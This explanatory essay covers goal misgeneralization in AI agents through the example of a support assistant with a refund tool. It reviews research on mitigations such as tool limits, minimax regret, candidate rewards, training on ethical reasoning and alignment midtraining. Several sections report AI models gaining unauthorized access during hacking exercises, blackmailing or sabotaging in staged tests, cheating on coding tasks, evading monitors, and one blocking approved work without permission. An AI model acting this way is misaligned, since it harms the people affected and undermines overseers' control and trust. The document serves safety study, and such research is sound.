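If the refund tool does lead the assistant to settle 9 more of every 100 complaints with money while leaving the fault unfixed, the provider can withhold the tool or limit what it does. The provider can also train the assistant on chats in which a refund or a repair happens without the other, or teach it why the repair matters.

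To compare these choices, suppose there are 2,000 tempting chats a month and the tool adds 180 bad refunds. Each costs $30, plus $40 for the technician the provider has to send later. But 500 customers a month are due a refund because of billing errors, and the assistant saves $8 of a clerk's time on each of these refunds it handles.

| Choice | Refunds due that the assistant handles | Extra bad refunds | Monthly result |
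|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 500 | 180 | −$8,600 |
| No tool | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Clerk checks all 680 refunds, at $5 each | 500 | 0 | $600 |
| Tool works only if the billing record shows an overcharge | 450 | 0 | $3,600 |
| Full tool, after training cuts the rise to 1 point | 500 | 20 | $2,600, minus the cost of training |

The full tool pays for itself only if it adds at most 57 bad refunds a month, a rise of just under 3 percentage points.

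### Withholding or narrowing the tool

The billing limit works best in this example because it allows only refunds that solve the customer's problem. A $20 cap would make bad refunds cheaper, but the assistant could still use them to get a "solved" just as easily.

A provider that can't check the reason for a refund can make refunds take more work. In the weighted model, the assistant switches to refunds if wB, its weight on the repair, is below the effort a refund saves, which was 0.3. If requiring a new line test on the refund form cut that saving to 0.05, the assistant would switch only if wB were below 0.05. But customers who are owed a refund would have to wait longer.

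Withholding a tool works regardless of what the agent values, so developers don't need to know its values. In its 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes Claude models that gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, and the company believes that isolating the exercises as intended would have prevented the incidents. It also wants its models to behave well when such barriers fail.

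Clear rules about permission are easier to add than a block, and they sometimes work. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of an exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly actions that only read data, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. However, the operator has to know which system to name, and the original instructions had not said which systems were off limits.

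### Training on cases that separate the features

If the provider wants the assistant to give refunds freely but with good judgment, it can include the refund tool in training. The training chats then need a grader who checks whether the assistant can tell which refunds it should give.

Training a model to be careful with some tools may not be enough to make it careful with new ones. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small language models as office assistants with 18 tools. The models learned to ask for confirmation before any action that can't be undone, such as deleting an event or sending an email. The researchers then tested them in an online shop whose tools, including one for refunds, were not in the training. One model, Qwen3-4B, completed 83% of the shop's tasks, up from 74% before training, but the habit of asking first carried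 over only partly, because the models had tied it to the names of the tools they knew. Stating each tool's effect in its description helped only a little.

Kovalenko and Redchych also found that examples of good behavior changed only the behavior they showed, and that training against examples of mistakes added nothing. If larger models learn the same way, the provider will need new training cases for each new tool.

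### Minimax regret

Someone still has to find the cases that separate the features, and they may be rare. *Regret* offers a way to search for them automatically. It is the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the score the agent gets. For a policy π in a level θ, with V as the expected score under the intended goal,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In the table below, the score is the chance that the line works the next day, and the assistant gives a refund whenever it can.

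| Case | Best possible score | Assistant's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router fault, no refund tool | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Router fault, refund tool available | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cable cut in the street | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training presents cases at a fixed frequency, so the middle case may rarely appear. *Minimax regret* training adds an adversary, a program that selects the cases with the highest regret. The assistant then repeatedly encounters router faults with the refund tool available, until it starts repairing them. An adversary that selected the cases with the lowest score could waste training on cut cables, which no chat can fix.

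*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that this works under ideal conditions. Let Λ be any mix of levels that the agent might encounter after deployment. If a policy's highest expected regret over all possible mixes is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve, then

V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(π′; Λ) − ε

The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum averages at most ε below optimal on any mix of levels. With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average, even if every level after deployment separates the features. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this if such levels are rare enough in training.

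The theorem requires that developers can train the agent on levels that separate the features once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. If the adversary only comes close to the worst mix, the guarantee weakens in proportion. A somewhat weaker version holds if the agent can't fully observe which level it is in.

The guarantee also covers only levels within a space that the developers specify in advance, with a fixed set of actions. An action's effects may differ between levels, so the provider could define some levels in which typing "I am refunding you $30" moves money and others in which it doesn't. The theorem would then cover the refund tool, but not a tool that nobody had included.

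In practice, the adversary has to estimate regret. The researchers tested two versions on the three small maze games described earlier. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, and the other, ACCEL, also creates slightly altered copies of them. They estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average score in a level from either the best score it had achieved there or the best possible score, which a program calculated exactly.

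In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the features, and some succeeded with less. Ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels that the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

These methods still fail in two situations. The first is when no training level separates the features, so the adversary has no such level to select. ACCEL overcame this only when the researchers let it edit levels in ways that could separate the features. The second is when the method underestimates regret. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are few chests, so its best score so far is below what is possible, which makes the estimated regret too low.

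A support company would have the same difficulty, because no program can calculate the best possible outcome of a chat. The company could estimate it from the best result any clerk or model has achieved on the same fault, but the assistant's regret would then look like zero on faults nobody has solved yet.

### Keeping several candidate rewards

Another approach is to let the agent learn more than one explanation of its reward and choose between them later. *CoinRun* tests this on the game in which agents ran past a coin that had moved. Its agent, ACE, first trained with the coin always at the end of the level. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared what the agent saw there with its earlier experience and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end.

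One version of the agent pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other version, a person looked at two images of success, one for each candidate, and chose the right one. That version then trained further in the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward. The last column below extends the earlier estimate for the standard agent to all four agents. It shows the share each got of the coins that the baseline missed.

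| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Share of the coins that the baseline missed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, always moves right | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% | 22% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% | 36% |

A single human choice therefore helped a lot, though the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result, since the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The method also needs observations from the new environment. The provider could collect them by letting the assistant try the refund tool on simulated customers, then ask a manager whether it counts as success when a customer is happy but their line is still dead. The manager could answer that easily, but the algorithm might not offer the right candidates when dozens of features are tied.

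Averaging the candidates is safer than choosing the wrong one, but it doesn't always prevent a shift. In the earlier example, one assistant gave equal weight to the customer's word and the repair. It turned down the ordinary refund but chose a larger one that also earned a glowing review.

A language model can help find the candidates. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo how a mouse agent behaved in mazes with the cheese in or near one corner. In 80% of queries, its output identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then moved the cheese around, used GPT-4 to judge pairs of the agent's attempts, and trained a new reward on those judgments. But they used this reward only in the original mazes. It helped in 7 of the 10 settings where the cheese's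 position varied. It had no effect when the cheese was always in exactly the same corner, because a better reward can't correct an agent that never encounters a case where the old and new rewards differ.

### Why safety training on chats was not enough

Language models can also learn from explanations, which Kutasov and colleagues studied after Claude 4 models failed Anthropic's blackmail test. They considered three possible causes of the failure: the safety training had rewarded such behavior by mistake, other training had generalized badly, or the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the main cause was the gap, because the safety training had included almost no tools. In unfamiliar agentic situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, including stories about AIs that turn on people.

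They give several pieces of evidence for this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was tied to the Claude character. Better safety data reduced misbehavior, and so did training the underlying model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs without changing the later training. The improvements also lasted through further reinforcement learning, which they might not have done if that training had been causing the problem. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because good examples could also have offset a tendency that came from somewhere else. Retraining Claude 4 from the start with tools in its safety training would have been a more direct test, but the team did not do this.

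### Teaching the reasons

In the main experiments, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training | Amount | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
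| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the 30-million-token set, every example showed the assistant acting correctly in a situation much like the test, yet the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. To get better responses, the researchers told the model that wrote them to be open about its uncertainty, respect rules and leave important decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the new model learned to reason this way without them.

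The advice chats were less similar to the test. In them, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave advice but had no tools and no dilemma of its own. Claude drafted and revised the user's request, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that final rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Skipping the revision of the user's request raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. According to the introduction, the advice chats reduced misbehavior to zero, but these comparisons imply a rate of about 1%.

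Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions in training. Under the weighted model, this may be because the same action can have different causes. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone might care about honesty, obey a rule against blackmail or expect to fail, and an explanation rules out some of these possibilities. But the final rewrite may also have made the answers clearer or more thorough, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

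The advice set also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, ahead of both sets of staged temptations. It is therefore a better example for the provider to follow than chats in which the assistant declines to issue a refund. The provider could write conversations in which a technician asks whether to close a ticket for a customer who has stopped complaining but still has a bad line, and the assistant explains why the repair comes first.

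Training on a large set of documents that combined texts about the constitution with positive stories also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefits of constitution documents persisted when the researchers added reinforcement learning.

### Tools that the model never needed

In an experiment on the gap between chats and tools, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to safety training in which a user makes a harmful request. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it. If this works, it would be an easy way to prepare a chat assistant for tools it doesn't yet have.

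According to the post's introduction, this training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment", while the results section reports "a small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better on the staged temptations during training. Both could be true, since a small gain in speed might add up to a large difference by the end, but the post gives no figures to check this. It is safer to rely on the results section because it describes what the researchers measured.

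They also made two changes at once, adding tools and making the instructions at the start of each conversation longer and more varied. Some of these instructions described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. The improvement might have come from the instructions alone. A company could test this by training four versions of a model: one with neither change, one with only the tools, one with only the new instructions, and one with both.

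Even a clear result would leave part of the problem unsolved, because a model learned from these examples to refuse in text while it had tools, but not which tool calls to make when a shortcut is available in a legitimate task.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. They note that their tests cover a finite set of failures and can't rule out others. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and warn that other companies may get different results.

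### When training fixes only the tested case

If the provider trains the assistant on its own test cases, the tests may stop detecting the problem before training has fixed it. The assistant with weights of 0.9 on the customer's word and 0.1 on the repair scored a refund at 0.8 and troubleshooting at 0.6. Training that penalizes bad refunds could raise its weight on the repair, or it could just lower the score of every refund. If it lowers that score by 0.3, refunds fall to 0.5 and the assistant passes the test. When the provider later lets it give away free months of service, which take the same effort as a refund, that option scores 0.8 and the assistant chooses it over troubleshooting.

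Raising the weight on the repair to 0.5 would prevent both shifts, because troubleshooting would then score 1.0. A test with free months can distinguish the two assistants, but a test with refunds can't. The provider should therefore reserve at least one kind of separation for testing.

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on staged temptations like those in the blackmail test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. *AM-Bench* (2026), an outside set of tests for agentic misalignment, similarly found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 7% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on temptations is only one possible cause of the gap.

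Models trained with better methods still need new tests. Claude Opus 4.6 belongs to the generation that passes the blackmail test, but when Lynch and colleagues put it in the scenario with an experiment it objected to, it blocked or changed the approved work without permission in 13 of 20 runs. It told the team each time, which makes this much less serious than secret sabotage. Opus 4.7 interfered in only 2 of 20 runs.

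### Do the lessons carry over?

Later studies disagree about how far good behavior spreads beyond its training. The most encouraging results come from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 independent tests, their model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. The gain was statistically significant on 30 tests, and 3 tests showed a significant decline. The model also became less deceptive about its use of tools, even though the conversations did not specifically train good behavior with tools.

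A version that used only health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is the best possible score. That is a large gain, but it still leaves a lot of cheating.

Training on documents has a weaker record. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs that behave well. In agentic tests, this model did not differ significantly from one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs or one trained on neither set. None of these models received safety training afterward, so the experiment doesn't test the combination of documents and later safety training that worked for Anthropic.

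*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the documents a model trained on before fine-tuning largely determined which of two tied features it pursued. The models chose which of five ships to send on a trade route. In 8,192 fine-tuning examples, maximizing profit and following a charter of rules favored the same ship. A model that had earlier trained on 190 million tokens that included documents about the charter followed it in 90% of cases where the two motives conflicted. A model that had instead trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit in 92%.

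But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, the first model followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts. It still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation, so a chat test would have missed the change. It also began to follow the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive, as the weighted model predicts.

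The same sensitivity can help a developer. With 164 examples that put the charter first, the profit-seeking model's preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%. A few well-chosen examples that separate the features may therefore achieve more than a large set of documents. Randomly placing 2% of the coins helped in a similar way in CoinRun. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of leading AI companies.

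They also found that reading about a rule without seeing it demonstrated doesn't reliably make a model follow it. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The provider's assistant might therefore still give away free months if it has only read that it shouldn't.

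*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests whether the reasons for rules matter. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on three versions of a constitution with the same five rules, including one against gaming evaluations. One version gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from American interests. They then trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

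Two of the trained versions, one given rules with a value behind them and one given rules alone, learned to cheat on impossible coding tasks. So did the original model, whose cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, and neither did continuing to reward good answers about the constitution in about a quarter of the training. On one set of tasks, automated monitors caught fewer of the trained models' cheats than of the original model's.

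This confirms the warning by Kutasov and colleagues that their methods may not prevent reward hacking. It is weaker evidence against their emphasis on reasons, because loyalty to a country is an odd reason for not cheating and the study trained each version only once. Some of the good behavior also remained. On short writing tasks, which were unlike the tasks in the coding training, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

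Models may retain more of the gains from safety training on agentic tasks when later training does not reward unsafe behavior. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), models kept 84% of these gains after the researchers trained them to be more helpful.

The provider should therefore stop using the customer's "solved" as a reward before it spends money on explanations. Retraining can also damage useful behavior. In the study by Sun, Liu and Weng, safety fine-tuning cut tool-calling accuracy from 64% to 17%. The new version therefore has to pass the paired trial again, and the provider should check that it still pays the 500 customers a month who are owed a refund.
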